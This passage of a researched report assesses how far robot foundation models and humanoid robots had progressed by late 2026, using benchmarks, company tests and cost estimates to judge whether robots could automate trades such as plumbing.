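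Optimists reply that language models also improved gradually until they were suddenly useful. The robotics company Generalist makes this comparison for GEN-1, a model it released in April 2026. It trained GEN-1 on half a million hours of data, mostly or entirely from devices worn by people. With about an hour of robot data per task, GEN-1 succeeded 99% of the time on jobs such as folding boxes and packing phones. The previous version averaged 64%, and a model without the earlier training averaged 19%. Generalist admits that GEN-1 fell short of 99% on some other tasks. In the successful tasks, GEN-1 repeated one job with similar objects, which is much easier than working in a different kitchen every day, but the results show that recordings of people can produce reliable robot skills.

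Touch data remain scarce. *EgoExplorer* (Zhang, 2026) describes 100 hours of recordings that combine video, body motion and touch, with an emphasis on professional work. The Dyna-2 video collection was ten thousand times larger.

### What more data can't fix

Enough varied recordings could plausibly teach a robot to recognize old valves from odd angles, choose the right tool and recover from common mistakes. Recordings that include touch could also teach it how a tight nut feels. They could make poor simulators less of a problem too, because a robot that learns from real contact needs less simulated contact. But more data will not fix hardware limits, such as fingers that are too weak or arms that are too thick.

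Hands are the hardest part of a robot to build. Most robots still use a gripper with two parallel fingers, a design from the mid-1960s. Brooks says nobody has made jointed fingers that are strong, tough and long-lasting enough for industry. Figure's newer hands have jointed fingers that can unscrew a bottle cap and detect a force of three grams, but a short film doesn't show how well they would work after a year of handling wet, gritty pipes.

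A plumber's hand also has to be firm for some tasks and yielding for others, and it switches between the two in an instant, many times in one job. Nakata (2026), in *A Water-Hydraulic, Electronics-Free Robotic Hand*, describes fingers driven by water pressure through long tubes. They can press with 144 newtons, enough to hold tools firmly. With air in the tubes, a finger gives way enough to stay in contact with a moving egg without breaking it.

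Battery life is another limit. The best four-legged robots run for about two hours, according to Rivière and Denain. Wheeled robots last 10 to 20 hours but struggle on slopes and rough ground, and many front doors have steps. A plumbing robot could plug into a socket in the customer's house, so battery life may matter less than whether it can get inside.

Humanoid robot prices in early 2026 ranged from $13,500 for a small Chinese model to $130,000 for Figure's. If Figure's robot lasted three years and worked 2,000 hours a year, it would cost about $22 an hour before repairs and electricity. At a quarter of a plumber's speed, it would cost about $87 to do what a plumber does in an hour. Better training data could lower that cost by making the robot faster, provided its fingers lasted the three years.

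## What robots could do by late 2026

At the start of 2026, robots were already picking goods in commercial warehouses, but none could assemble a dressing table. Rivière and Denain concluded this for Epoch AI in February, after reviewing the best robot's performance on each of fourteen tasks. They considered only robots that act without human control, which excludes most industrial robots. Their ratings provide a baseline for measuring what changed over the rest of the year.

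A five-level scale describes how far robots have progressed on a task. At the "early research stage", robots have done only fragments of the task. At "significant limits in lab", they have shown individual skills under severe constraints. A task is "validated in lab" once robots can do most of it fairly reliably in a controlled setting. "Pilot deployment" means real use in a limited area or for a limited purpose, and "production deployment" means commercial use that has proved its economic value.

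| Task | Rating in February 2026 | Main reason |
|---|---|---|
| Picking varied goods in a warehouse | Production deployment | Companies use such robots, with over 99% reliability |
| Folding basic laundry | Validated in lab | Reliable on towels, less so on other clothes |
| Tidying a bedroom | Validated in lab | Robots did every part, but often not on the first try |
| Cleaning a kitchen | Significant limits in lab | No robot did the whole job |
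| Connecting cables inside a PC | Significant limits in lab | Robots managed only sockets that were easy to reach |
| Assembling IKEA furniture | Early research stage | No robot used the tools or handled the varied parts |
| Cooking simple meals | Early research stage | Robots had isolated skills, such as grilling meat |

Warehouse picking got the top rating largely because a company can arrange a warehouse around its robots. Amazon's Vulcan, a fixed arm, handles items as varied as books and bags of sweets at close to human speed. It works in an area without people and signals for help when it can't handle an item.

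Robots' success with laundry depended on the item. A robot from DYNA Robotics folded more than 200,000 towels for ten commercial clients in three months, but towels are simple and uniform. Physical Intelligence's robots succeeded with 95% of T-shirts and shorts but only 75% of harder items such as jeans. The company also had the best evidence on bedrooms. Its model trained on data from about 104 homes did nearly as well in new homes as a model trained in those homes.

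To pass the kitchen test, a robot had to load and start a dishwasher, clean and put away other items, and clear debris from the surfaces. Several robots did one or two of these jobs. The cooking test was stricter because the robot also had to learn new recipes from fewer than ten demonstrations and couldn't undo mistakes such as burning the food.

The cable rating shows how much the setting matters. The Chinese battery maker CATL says its humanoid robots plug connectors into battery packs at human speed with 99% reliability, even though the attached cables twist and sag. Such cables are harder to handle than the rigid connectors in most laboratory tests. But the robots work on a production line, where the sockets are accessible and always in the same place, while an electrician has to find the cable before working on it.

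### Transfer matters more than speed

Rivière and Denain concluded that the main bottleneck was transfer, meaning success on objects, places or tasks not in the training data. Most demonstrations showed a robot doing one task in the setting where it had trained, and they advise against assuming that it could do the task elsewhere. Physical Intelligence's *π0.5* (2025) had also called generalization a bigger challenge than agility or dexterity.

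Robots were also typically three to ten times slower than people. Rivière and Denain considered this less serious, because a robot can work 20 hours a day, and a household robot can work while its owner is out. Even at 20 hours a day, though, a robot that is four times slower than a person does only five hours' worth of human work. That could be worth paying for if the robot is cheap, but a plumbing robot couldn't work those hours, because few customers want repairs done in the middle of the night. A slow robot would also leave customers waiting longer for their water to come back on.

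In the trades, a robot's ability to transfer its skills to unfamiliar jobs matters more than its speed. Many customers would hire a slow robot that could replace a valve it had never seen, but they would have no use for a fast one that could replace only the valve in its maker's laboratory. A plumbing robot would also have to cope with familiar objects in unfamiliar conditions. Rivière and Denain note that kitchen robots had not shown they could handle dried food as well as fresh food, or a nearly full dishwasher as well as a nearly empty one. Corroded pipes pose the same kind of problem for a robot that has practised on clean ones.

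### How a robot foundation model learns

Most of the leading systems are robot foundation models, which learn in two stages. During pretraining, the model sees recordings of people or robots at work and learns to predict each movement from what the cameras and other sensors recorded just before it. In a simplified version, training reduces the average error

*L*(θ) = mean of ‖*a* − *f*<sub>θ</sub>(*o*)‖²,

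where *o* is what the sensors recorded, *a* is the movement that followed and *f*<sub>θ</sub>(*o*) is the model's prediction. The symbol θ stands for the model's weights, the numbers that determine its behaviour. Training changes them in small steps,

θ<sub>new</sub> = θ − η∇*L*(θ),

where ∇*L*(θ) is the direction in which the error rises fastest and η sets the size of the step. Each of these is called a gradient step.

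Developers then fine-tune the model by training it further on recordings of the particular task and robot. Some also let the robot practise and reinforce what works. In 1,800 real and 47,000 simulated trials, Toyota Research Institute compared a pretrained model that had been fine-tuned with models that had each learned only one task. According to Rivière and Denain, the pretrained model did at least as well on nearly every task.

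Companies organise their models differently. Figure's *Helix* describes a model with a slow part that interprets the scene and the instruction, and a fast part that adjusts the robot's movements 200 times a second. In Helix 02, the version that unloaded the dishwasher, Figure extended the fast part's control from the upper body to the whole robot, including its legs and individual fingers.

Generalist and Physical Intelligence also disagree about what the model should learn from. Generalist pretrains only on recordings of people, so its model gets no robot data until fine-tuning. Physical Intelligence uses a lot of robot data, and it found that varied robot data helped its models learn from people. Without pretraining, its models represented human and robot movements as unrelated kinds of data. As pretraining became more diverse, the two representations overlapped more, and performance on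 unfamiliar tasks tended to rise with the overlap.

Physical Intelligence's π0.7 adds more detailed instructions during training. Along with the name of the task, the model gets a fuller description, computer-generated pictures of intermediate goals and notes about each recording. These specify how to do the task as well as what to do, so the model can learn from very different kinds of recordings. It can operate kitchen appliances in several stages in places it has never seen. It has also folded laundry with a robot that had no previous training on that task, by drawing on what other robots had learned. *RDT2*, presented at the machine-learning conference ICML in 2026, has the same aim and uses over 10,000 hours of demonstrations that people recorded with a handheld device.

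If skills move easily between robots, a company that designs a better hand won't have to collect all its data again. That would help automate plumbing, because plumbing robots will probably need different hands from those of today's towel-folding robots.

### From 64% to 99%

Generalist's 99% average for GEN-1 comes from only three tasks, on which earlier models had done very unevenly.

| Task | No pretraining | GEN-0 (November 2025) | GEN-1 (April 2026) |
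|---|---|---|---|
| Servicing robot vacuums | 2% | 50% | 99% |
| Folding boxes | 13% | 81% | 99% |
| Packing phones | 42% | 62% | 99% |
| **Average** | 19% | 64% | 99% |

The rise from 19% to 64% is good evidence that pretraining helps, because Generalist compared GEN-0 with a version that had not been pretrained. The rise from 64% to 99% doesn't show what more data would achieve on its own, because Generalist gave GEN-1 more computing power as well as more data, improved its algorithms, and let the robots learn from experience.

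GEN-1 was also faster than earlier models, folding a box in about 12 seconds rather than 34. This supports Rivière and Denain's view that speed was not the hardest problem.

GEN-1 serviced vacuums more than 200 times in a row without help. Encouragingly, the task with the worst starting point improved most. But GEN-1 had trained for that one job with about an hour of robot data, which differs from home repair, where a repairer doesn't get an hour's practice on each customer's machine.

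### Learning from one demonstration

In August 2026 Generalist cut the hour of practice to a few seconds, though for much simpler tasks and with less success. Its *GEN-1.5 Embodied Foundation Models are One-Shot Learners* reports tests on ten short tasks, such as opening a jar, undoing a zip and taking money out of a wallet.

GEN-1.5 can hold 30 seconds of sights and movements in its memory. A person records a 3- to 12-second demonstration, typically with a pair of handheld grippers, and places it in that memory. The rest holds what the robot is currently sensing. The model infers the goal from the demonstration and attempts the same task, with no change to its weights. It succeeded 59% of the time on average.

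When Generalist fine-tuned the model for ten gradient steps on five minutes of data per task, or about 50 demonstrations, its success rate rose to 83%. Earlier robot models often needed tens of thousands of steps. The ten steps changed the weights by less than 0.15%, which supports Generalist's description of this kind of learning as "closer to reminding the model of something it nearly knows".

If pretraining on data of people handling thousands of containers has already taught GEN-1.5 most of the skill of opening a jar, one demonstration may be enough. It might need far more demonstrations for a compression fitting, which few people ever handle. Whether it can learn plumbing tasks as quickly therefore depends partly on whether its pretraining data include similar work.

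The model sometimes went beyond its examples. After five minutes of demonstrations of sweeping a block into a bowl with a brush, the robot was given a dustpan, and it scooped up the block and tipped it into the bowl. Generalist found nothing similar in the training data. A model that had learned to twist the lid off a jar could also open unfamiliar cups and bottles. A plumbing robot would need this kind of transfer to work on a valve unlike any it had seen.

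GEN-1.5 could also link two demonstrations into one continuous action, such as unzipping a pouch and then taking out the money. But ten three-second demonstrations would fill its memory, leaving no room for what the robot was doing. Replacing a valve takes far more than ten short actions, so the model would need a longer memory or another system to give it the next demonstration at the right time.

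### Thirty unfamiliar homes

In September 2026, Figure ran the most informative test of whether robots' skills transfer to unfamiliar homes. It rented 30 homes in the San Francisco Bay Area, where its robots tidied toys, folded towels and made beds. PyTorchKR's *Helix 2.5, 처음 보는 30개 집에서 집안일을 수행한 휴머노이드 모델* (2026) gives the counts from Figure's announcement.

| Chore (140 trials each) | What counted as success | Without pretraining | Helix 2.5 |
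|---|---|---|---|
| Tidying toys | All 13 to 15 toys in the basket | 7 (5%) | 56 (40%) |
| Folding towels | All four folded and in the basket | 12 (9%) | 87 (62%) |
| Making a bed | Pillows and duvet in place, duvet spread out | 16 (11%) | 94 (67%) |
| **Total** | | 35 (8%) | 237 (56%) |

(Figure's text gives 9% for the model without pretraining, but the counts come to 8.3%.)

Figure called the results "zero-shot", meaning that the model had no prior training on the homes or the objects in them. Figure collected no data in the 30 homes and checked that the toys, towels and bedding did not appear in its recordings of the chores. It did train the model on the chores themselves, fine-tuning a separate version of Helix 2.5 for each one with data from other places, and then used that version unchanged in every home.

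The test was fairly strict. The robots got no credit for a partly finished chore, and a trial counted as a failure if a person had to step in for safety. Chores also had time limits, such as three minutes for each towel. According to 爱范儿's *Figure 让机器人第一次空手进陌生人家* (2026), Figure ran the evaluation blind, which is reassuring because the company was testing its own product.

Both models had the same design, chore data and test conditions, so the gap between 8% and 56% measures the effect of pretraining. The gap is much too large to be due to chance. The 56% itself is less certain. If all 420 trials were independent, the 95% confidence interval would run from about 52% to 61%. But about 14 trials took place in each home, and a robot that struggles in a cramped bedroom once will probably struggle there again, so the true range is wider.

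Pretraining also reduced the data needed for each chore. *A new AI model for general-purpose humanoid robots* (Fox, 2026) reports that Helix 2.5 needed half as much data as a comparable version of Helix 02, which had trained in the place where it would work.

### Does 56% count as generalization?

Two of Figure's rivals thought the results were poor. 极客公园's *Figure AI 宣称找到了机器人版 scaling law，同行却说它其实根本不会泛化* (2026) reports that Tony Zhao, chief executive of the home-robot company Sunday Robotics, defined useful work as generalization plus reliability and pointed out that the robots failed nearly half the time. Nikolai Ensslen, who is also developing humanoid robots, said the numbers proved that learning by imitation doesn't generalize.

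Ensslen's conclusion depends on a very demanding definition of generalization, under which a system must work every time in a new place. Many human apprentices don't meet that standard either. A robot that makes two out of three beds in homes it has never entered has clearly transferred some of what it learned.

Zhao's criticism matters more to anyone who wants to buy a robot. Rivière and Denain thought a robot that did laundry and cleaning with more than 90% reliability could find a large market at about $20,000. Helix 2.5 fell well short of that reliability. Sunday's own model, ACT-2, folded 778 of 785 garments, or 99.1%. The two results aren't directly comparable, because Figure's robot had to fold four towels in a row and put them all in a basket. If each item is an independent attempt, Figure's 62% success rate for four towels implies about 89% per towel, and Sunday's rate implies 96%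 for four garments. That narrows the gap, but Figure's robot would still have made roughly twelve times as many mistakes per item.

极客公园's reporter also thought that the rented homes still looked like 30 well-lit show homes. A family's home would have more clutter, pets and children. Figure's chief executive, Adcock (2026), released four hours of video from the homes, which is far better evidence than a short clip. The video is too short to show every trial at normal speed, though, because four towels took more than five minutes in one demonstration, according to 智东西's *Figure新模型来了，零样本走进30个陌生家庭干家务，验证人机转换Scaling Law* (2026).

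Failures would matter even more in plumbing, where mistakes are harder to undo. Still, the results from the 30 homes are the best evidence so far that a robot can use a physical skill in an unfamiliar house. Many people thought robots' inability to do this would protect plumbers' jobs.

### What more data can be expected to do

Figure pretrained Helix 2.5 entirely on Index, its collection of videos of people at work. According to Figure's *Introducing Index*, anyone can record tasks through an app and get paid. The company screens the videos for quality and fraud, removes near-duplicates, rebalances the mix of tasks and adds written descriptions. Most of Figure's examples are chores or routine jobs in businesses, but people have also recorded themselves changing oil.

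By October, according to Fox, more than 90,000 people a week were contributing, and Index was growing by about 35 minutes of recordings every second. At that rate it would take 48 years to collect the 100,000 years of data in Goldberg's comparison with language models. Figure was collecting 30 minutes a second when it launched Index and wants to reach a hundred times that rate, which would cut the time to about seven months. Both estimates count raw uploads, some of which the company discards. Even so, the quantity of human video no longer looks like the main obstacle.

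Figure also tested whether more data made the model better. It trained four models on increasing amounts of Index data, the largest eight times the smallest, and kept everything else the same. Each doubling reduced the error in predicting the robot's next movement. The trend was regular enough for Figure to forecast the largest run's result from the smaller ones, missing by 0.54% of the total change, according to 腾讯科技's *Figure租了30套房，让机器人挨家“考核家务”*.

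This is a scaling law, a regular relationship between the amount of training and a model's performance. Similar laws gave AI companies the confidence to spend billions of dollars on language models, and Figure has committed $3.5 billion to computing for Helix. But this law describes how well the model predicts movements, not how often the robot finishes a chore. A robot can predict nearly every movement well and still fail to finish because it drops the last toy. Figure published chore completion rates only for no Index pretraining and full pretraining, and two results aren't enough to tell whether the next doubling of pretraining would raise the rate by ten percentage points or one.

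The earlier experiment with the Dyna-2 model did measure finished tasks, and the success rate rose by about 11 percentage points with each tenfold increase in human video. If Helix improved at that rate, it would need more than a thousand times as much data to get from 56% to 90%. The two companies used different robots and tasks, so this estimate is rough, but it suggests that more data alone may not close the gap quickly. Better methods can speed up progress, as they did for GEN-1.

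It is also unclear how much of the improvement came from broad experience and how much from practice at similar chores. None of the three test chores made up more than 1.9% of the Index data, which 腾讯科技 presents as a sign that the model hadn't simply practised them. But at 35 minutes of raw video a second, 1.9% could be as much as 960 hours from a single day. A model trained on thousands of hours of bed-making may do less well at a job that makes up a thousandth of a per cent of its data, as many plumbing repairs probably would.

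### Cheaper ways to build a specialist robot

A company that wants to build a plumbing robot no longer has to create its own foundation model. In October 2026 Physical Intelligence opened a test version of a service that lets other companies upload their data, fine-tune its latest models and run them over the internet. Its *Frontier Models for Every Robot* (2026) describes a wheel loader in Utah that used the company's technology to load a dump truck at a commercial site with nobody in the cab. Another firm, Almond, spent four days using the service to teach its robot to smooth rough edges off parts for its own assembly.

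The developers collect demonstrations, train the model, try it on the robot and use the failures to decide what to record next. A plumbing company could do the same, starting with one common repair. Some early users had trouble with network connections, which would be inconvenient on a job in a basement. Physical Intelligence says that robotic construction, surgery and warehouse automation each still take "an entire company" to tackle. The service reduces the work of training a model, but someone still has to build the arm, record the demonstrations and pay for any leaks the robot causes.

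Progress in general-purpose AI could also help. 极客公园 reports that some people in the industry now expect more from general models such as GPT-6 because these can attempt an unfamiliar task, identify what went wrong and correct their mistakes. They are not yet good substitutes for specialised robot models. In Anthropic's tests, language models handled objects far better when they worked through a pretrained robot model than when they controlled the arm directly. The strongest language models also improved results on tasks that the robot model couldn't do alone, whereas earlier ones had mostly hindered it. If that continues, each new generation of general models will make existing robots somewhat more useful, even without better hands.

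### Independent tests

Companies ran most of these tests on their own robots and chose the tasks. Independent results are worse. Robots failed about 88% of household tasks, according to Stanford's AI Index, an annual review of the field, as reported in *Humanoid Robot Hype Meets an 88% Household Task Fail Rate* (Ticong, 2026). Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* put the failure rate of AI agents, which do tasks on computers, at roughly one in three. The report came out in April, before GEN-1.5 and Helix 2.5. Failure rates also depend heavily on which tasks the testers choose, so the 88% figure can't be compared directly with Helix 2.5's 44%.

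The best way to compare models is to give them the same tasks on the same robots, but this is expensive because someone has to supply the hardware and reset the scene after every attempt. It Can Think's *How do We Quantify Progress in Robotics?* describes RoboArena, a community service that spreads the work among volunteers. They compare two models at a time, and the results feed into an Elo rating, the system that ranks chess players. In the standard version, a model with rating *R*<sub>A</sub> should beat one with rating *R*<sub>B</sub> with probability

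1 / (1 + 10<sup>(*R*<sub>B</sub> − *R*<sub>A</sub>)/400</sup>).

A model rated 100 points above another wins about 64% of their comparisons. The ratings are useful for choosing between models, but they don't measure whether either is good enough for the job, because one model would still rank first even if every model failed to loosen a nut.

Evaluators can also manipulate such rankings by reporting only the comparisons that favour a particular model. Some teams that volunteered to judge RoboArena comparisons often failed to complete the ones they were assigned, according to It Can Think's *What Do Robotics Leaderboards Tell Us About The State of Robot Learning?*.

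### Which ratings are out of date

The ratings for laundry and bedrooms look the most dated. DYNA's commercial towel folding was close to a pilot in February, and ACT-2's results with garments suggest that reliable folding no longer requires uniform items. In bedrooms, Rivière and Denain found that demonstrations were slow and that Figure had shown no transfer to new places. Figure's *Helix-02 Bedroom Tidy* later showed two robots resetting a bedroom in under two minutes, and Helix 2.5 made beds in homes it had never seen. Neither result is strictly a pilot, because no customers relied on the robots, but both tasks are now near the top of "validated in lab".

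Robots have also made progress in sorting packages. Rivière and Denain based their rating of "validated in lab" on an hour-long demonstration by Figure, and Helix 02 has since run a logistics task for 200 hours, according to Tencent Technology (腾讯科技). Progress is less clear in inserting small objects, which they rated "significant limits in lab". GEN-1 packed phones with 99% reliability, but their rating criteria also required success with unfamiliar objects, such as a new key in a new lock.

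The evidence for changing the lower ratings is weaker. π0.7 can operate kitchen appliances in new places, which removes one objection to kitchen robots but doesn't show that they can clean a whole kitchen. GEN-1.5 can learn a short action from a single demonstration. The cooking test also requires learning from a single demonstration, but a recipe is much longer. None of these results involves assembling furniture or routing cables through a cramped case, the two tasks on the list that most resemble a carpenter's or an electrician's work.

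None of the fourteen tasks is a trade job. Rivière and Denain mention construction robots, but these mostly handle single steps such as bricklaying, demolition and surveying. The results closest to trade work are only parts of it. CATL's robots plug in flexible cables, GEN-1 services vacuums and GEN-1.5 twists off lids.

Figure's test would be easy to adapt for plumbing. A company could take a robot to 30 unfamiliar houses, have it replace several valves in each, and count a job as a failure if a person had to step in or the pipe was leaking a day later. A score of 56% would be far too low for customers, but it would be the first solid sign that the capability date for plumbing was close.

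## From working robots to automated trades

Even if a robot replaced valves in 30 unfamiliar houses without a leak, it would not immediately put plumbers out of work. Before a plumbing firm could manage with fewer people, factories would have to build the robot in large numbers, it would have to cost less per repair than a plumber, someone would have to take responsibility for its mistakes, and the firm would have to reorganise its jobs around it. Waymo took 17 years to go from its first road tests to about 1% of American ride-hailing trips, even though it could buy ready-made cars.

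### What a robot plumber would cost

The cost of getting a robot to do as much work as a plumber does in an hour is roughly

*C* = (*P*(1/*L* + *u*)/*H* + *S*/*N*) / *v*,

where *P* is the robot's price, *L* its working life in years, *u* its yearly upkeep as a share of the price and *H* the hours it works each year. *S* is the hourly cost of a supervisor, *N* the number of robots that one supervisor watches, and *v* the robot's speed as a fraction of a plumber's.

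This estimate assumes that a plumber costs an employer $45 an hour, about $30 of it in wages and the rest in taxes and benefits. It also assumes that a robot works 2,000 hours a year for three years at half a plumber's speed, that upkeep costs 15% of the robot's price each year, and that one plumber, at the same hourly cost, supervises four robots. *Humanoid robots are starting real jobs* (Sellers, 2026) cites a Forbes calculation that the humanoids sold in the first half of 2026 cost about $29,600 on average. A robot with hands good enough for plumbing would probably cost more, so the table also gives results for a $100,000 robot.

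| Assumptions | $29,600 robot | $100,000 robot |
|---|---|---|
| As above | $37 | $71 |
| One plumber watches 20 robots | $19 | $53 |
| One plumber watches one robot | $104 | $138 |
| Robot works as fast as a plumber | $18 | $35 |
| Robot wears out after a month | $382 | $1,238 |

On the basic assumptions, the cheaper robot costs less than the plumber's $45, but it costs far more if it needs constant supervision. Even a free robot would save money only if *N* × *v* were greater than 1. At half speed, that means one plumber has to watch more than two robots. The last row is plausible too. Lambert (2026) reports in *Tesla pushes Optimus deliveries to late 2027, says hands still a problem* that Elon Musk, Tesla's chief executive, said the company still has to make sure its Optimus robot doesn't wear out after a month of use.

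These figures leave out failed jobs and damage. A two-hour repair costs $90 with a plumber and about $74 with the cheaper robot, which takes four hours. If a plumber has to redo the failed jobs, the $16 saving disappears once the robot fails more than about 18% of the time. In September 2026, Figure's robots failed at 44% of much easier chores in unfamiliar homes. Even rare damage could erase the saving. One $10,000 flood in 600 jobs would be enough, if a plumber would have avoided it.

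Travel further raises the cost of using robots in homes. Until a driverless van can deliver a robot that walks to the front door by itself, a person has to bring it, and that person could often do the repair. On a large building site, one worker can look after several robots all day, so robots will probably save money there first.

Trying out robots is expensive too. Sellers reports that Agility Robotics charges employers about $500,000 for a trial of Digit, its warehouse humanoid. At $45 an hour, that would pay for more than 11,000 hours of a plumber's work. A firm with three plumbers can't spread the fee over as much work as a distribution company with a large warehouse can.

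### Licences and liability

Many American states license plumbers and electricians and let apprentices work under a licensed person, who is responsible for their work. The simplest legal route for a robot might be to work under a licence holder too. But some states limit how many apprentices each qualified electrician can supervise, in some cases to one. If regulators applied a limit of one to robots, *N* would be 1 and the cheaper robot would cost $104 an hour, however well its software worked.

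A homeowner's own robot might avoid this problem, since many places let people do some repairs in their own homes without a licence. But if the robot caused a flood, it would still be unclear who should pay, because the cause could be a worn gripper, a bad software update or a remote supervisor who told the robot to keep turning. Insurers would charge a lot to cover that risk until they had seen enough claims, and a manufacturer that accepted the risk would have good reason to restrict the robot to easy jobs.

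### How many robots there are

Manufacturers shipped close to 25,000 humanoids in the first half of 2026, compared with about 18,500 in all of 2025, according to figures from the market research firm IDC that Sellers reports. About 70% went to research labs, schools, exhibitions and government centres that collect training data. Around 30%, or 7,500 robots, went into real-world work, up from about 16% in 2025.

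Nobody has an exact count of humanoid robot shipments. ChinaTechNews' *Humanoid Robot Shipments Surge in China* (2026) gives totals from two research firms, 19,100 from Smart Analytics Global and more than 22,000 from Counterpoint, while a Chinese industry alliance claimed over 30,000 for Chinese companies alone. The firms disagree even more about what the robots do. Smart Analytics Global put industrial and commercial uses at more than 70% of shipments, according to TechRepublic's *Humanoid Robot Shipments Surge 272% as Chinese Vendors Capture 97% Share* (2026).

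The difference may come partly from definitions, since a robot that greets shoppers could count as either commercial or an exhibit. IDC's figure seems to better reflect how many robots are at work. Counterpoint Research (2026) found that Unitree had 31% of the market and was especially strong in research and education. If most of Unitree's robots went to labs and schools, nearly every other company's robots would have to be at work for the 70% figure to be right.

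IDC also raised its forecast within months. In April, IDC (2026) expected shipments to pass 510,000 by 2030, and by September it expected more than 750,000, according to 凤凰网's *今年上半年全球人形机器人出货近2.5万台同比增长432.1%，中国独占1.9万台* (2026). If manufacturers ship 50,000 this year, they would have to nearly double output every year to reach 750,000 in 2030, and would ship about 1.5 million robots over the five years. Neura's target of five million by 2030 is more than three times that total for the whole industry.

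Tesla's plans show how slowly a production line can reach full output. In October 2025 the company planned to have a line for a million robots a year by the end of 2026, according to Tesla North's *Tesla Q3 2025 Earnings Call* (2025). A year later most of the line was in place, but Musk said it would take at least another year to reach the full rate of about 20,000 robots a week. In September 2026 Tesla was making several hundred a week, the robots' hands were breaking, and suppliers were struggling to keep up, according to *Tesla ramps Optimus to hundreds a week, but the robots can't generalize* (Lambert, 2026). The forecast was nearly right about when the line would be built, but far too early if it meant that Tesla would be making a million robots a year by then.

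Musk blames the novelty of the parts. An electric car can use wheels and windscreens from existing suppliers, but for Optimus "there is no supply chain", he said on a call transcribed by AllMind. *Optimus开始生产，马斯克却给人形机器人降温了* (易, 2026) reports that the robot has about 10,000 parts and that the slowest one to arrive limits how fast it can be produced. Tesla hasn't disclosed orders for the robot or revenue from its sales.

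In July 2026 the Federal Communications Commission stopped approving new models of foreign-made mobile robots, though manufacturers can keep selling models it has already approved. IDC's *What Does the US Robotics Ban on Foreign Imports Really Mean?* (2026) estimates that in the worst case, the rule would leave the US humanoid market 58% below its previous forecast by 2030. American manufacturers also depend on Chinese motors, batteries and rare earths. The $29,600 average price reflects a market that Chinese companies dominate, so an American plumbing firm might have to pay considerably more.

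### One task in one place

In the best-known pilots, robots move things around factories and warehouses. BMW used Figure's robots for 11 months at its plant in Spartanburg, South Carolina, where they loaded more than 90,000 sheet-metal parts, or about 380 per working day. Figure then retired the robots, and BMW is now testing a different company's humanoid in Leipzig.

Digit has moved more than 100,000 totes, or plastic boxes for goods, at a Georgia warehouse run by the logistics company GXO. According to Agility, it also moved about 25,000 in the parts maker Schaeffler's factories, with roughly 98% accuracy. If the other 2% were failures, Digit failed about 500 times there. Factory workers can put a dropped box back on the shelf, but 500 bad repairs would seriously harm a small plumbing firm.

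These pilots show that a humanoid can do paid work for months, but they provide little evidence about the trades because each robot did one task in one controlled area. The research firm Gartner expects that through 2028, fewer than 100 companies will take humanoids beyond experiments, and fewer than 20 will put them into regular use in manufacturing or supply chains. Tesla also plans to start with industrial customers.

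| Forecast | Date due | Status in December 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Tesla, 2025: a line for a million robots a year | End of 2026 | Most of the line installed, output far lower |
| Musk, 2026: first Optimus deliveries to other companies | Around the end of 2027 | Open |
| Musk, 2026: 20,000 Optimus robots a week | Late 2027 at the earliest | Open |
| Gartner, 2026: fewer than 20 companies with humanoids in production | End of 2028 | Open |
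| IDC, 2026: no mass production by US humanoid makers before this date | End of 2028 | Open |
| IDC, 2026: more than 750,000 humanoids shipped a year | 2030 | Open |

Some of these forecasts conflict. EconoTimes' *Tesla’s Optimus Could Reach Large-Scale Production Around Q4 2027, Musk Says* (2026) reports a date about a year before IDC expects any American company to reach large-scale production. At most one of these forecasts can be right, unless "large-scale" means something different in each.

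### What robots do on building sites

Contractors already use robots, but mostly for measuring. BuiltWorlds (2026), which researches construction technology, reported that 79% of the contractors it surveyed had used robots on site to some degree in 2026, up from 29% in 2025. The real increase was probably much smaller, because BuiltWorlds had originally reported 46% for 2025, down from 65% in 2024 (Building Design+Construction, *Contractors increasingly view construction robotics favorably*, 2025).

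BuiltWorlds' *2026 Annual Equipment & Robotics Benchmarking Report* (2026) reports that robot use rose by nearly 45%, which would take the 46% to about 67%. That matches the sum of the 32% who had only tried robots, the 19% who used them selectively and the 16% who used them regularly. On those figures, robot use is roughly back at its 2024 level.

BuiltWorlds' *2026 Equipment & Robotics* (2026) found that 45% used robots for layout and 35% for scanning or documenting what workers had built. No other use exceeded 6%. Layout means marking the floor to show where walls, pipes and cables will go, traditionally with tape measures and chalk lines. A robot from Dusty Robotics instead drives across the floor and prints the plan from a digital model. Contractor (2026) explains that greater precision can help the firms that install pipes and ducts avoid redoing work.

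Robots that do more of the handwork each take on one repetitive part of it. The lift manufacturer Schindler has a robot that drills holes for anchor bolts in lift shafts, where the same pattern repeats on every floor. Canvas, a drywall robot, fills the joints between boards and sands them smooth, according to Construction Owners, but people still hang the boards. The SAM bricklaying robot lays long straight walls while a mason beside it tidies the mortar and handles the corners. An Australian machine, Hadrian X, sticks large blocks together with adhesive instead of mortar.

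| Trade | What robots do on some sites | What people still do |
|---|---|---|
| Electrical work | Mark positions, drill ceilings | Pull cables, connect them, find faults |
| Plumbing | Mark pipe routes, scan finished work | Join pipes, replace valves, find leaks |
| Drywall | Fill and sand joints | Hang boards, finish awkward corners |
| Bricklaying | Lay straight runs | Build corners, finish joints, repair old walls |

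According to Thibault (2026), in *New construction robots gain traction on jobsites*, small machines that repeat one task have done best on building sites for years, but that is starting to change. The startup Zinova is trying to build a more general robot. Most power tools have a pistol grip and a trigger, so Zinova built a simple clamp that holds the tool and pulls the trigger, along with a sensor that measures force and vibration. Koetsier (2026), in *Construction Robots Just Took A Giant Leap Forward*, describes a demonstration in which the robot made a concrete wall panel, including the drilling, steel reinforcement and smoothing. The clamp avoids the need for a dexterous hand in jobs done mainly with a power tool, but not for tasks such as feeling for a cable inside a wall, as electricians do.

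A robot that takes over one task can still reduce the number of people a contractor needs. If marking and drilling take up 10% of an electrician's time and robots do four-fifths of that work, the contractor saves 8% of the hours, or about one person in a crew of twelve. But the contractor has to reorganise the work to get that saving, for example by clearing a whole floor so that the robot can mark it in one go. And if demand for electrical work grows by 9%, the contractor needs as many electricians as before. A self-employed plumber who saves 8% of the week finishes earlier or fits in another customer.

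### Free repairs as training data

No robot on those sites does home repairs, where every visit is different. HUMXN, the AI lab that offers free repairs in exchange for recordings, is trying to capture that variety in its data. Tom's Hardware reports that the offer also covers heating and cooling, air-duct cleaning and carpet cleaning. Carpet cleaning varies much less from house to house than pipe repair, so a robot could probably learn it sooner.

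Rare repairs take many visits to record. Suppose a particular fitting fails in one visit out of 500, each repair gives ten minutes of useful video, and each visit costs the lab $200. An hour of video of that repair would take 3,000 visits and cost $600,000, although the same visits would also record hundreds of other repairs. A well-funded robotics company could afford that. For now, the scheme mainly affects plumbers by giving them more paid work.

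### Changing the pipe instead of copying the plumber

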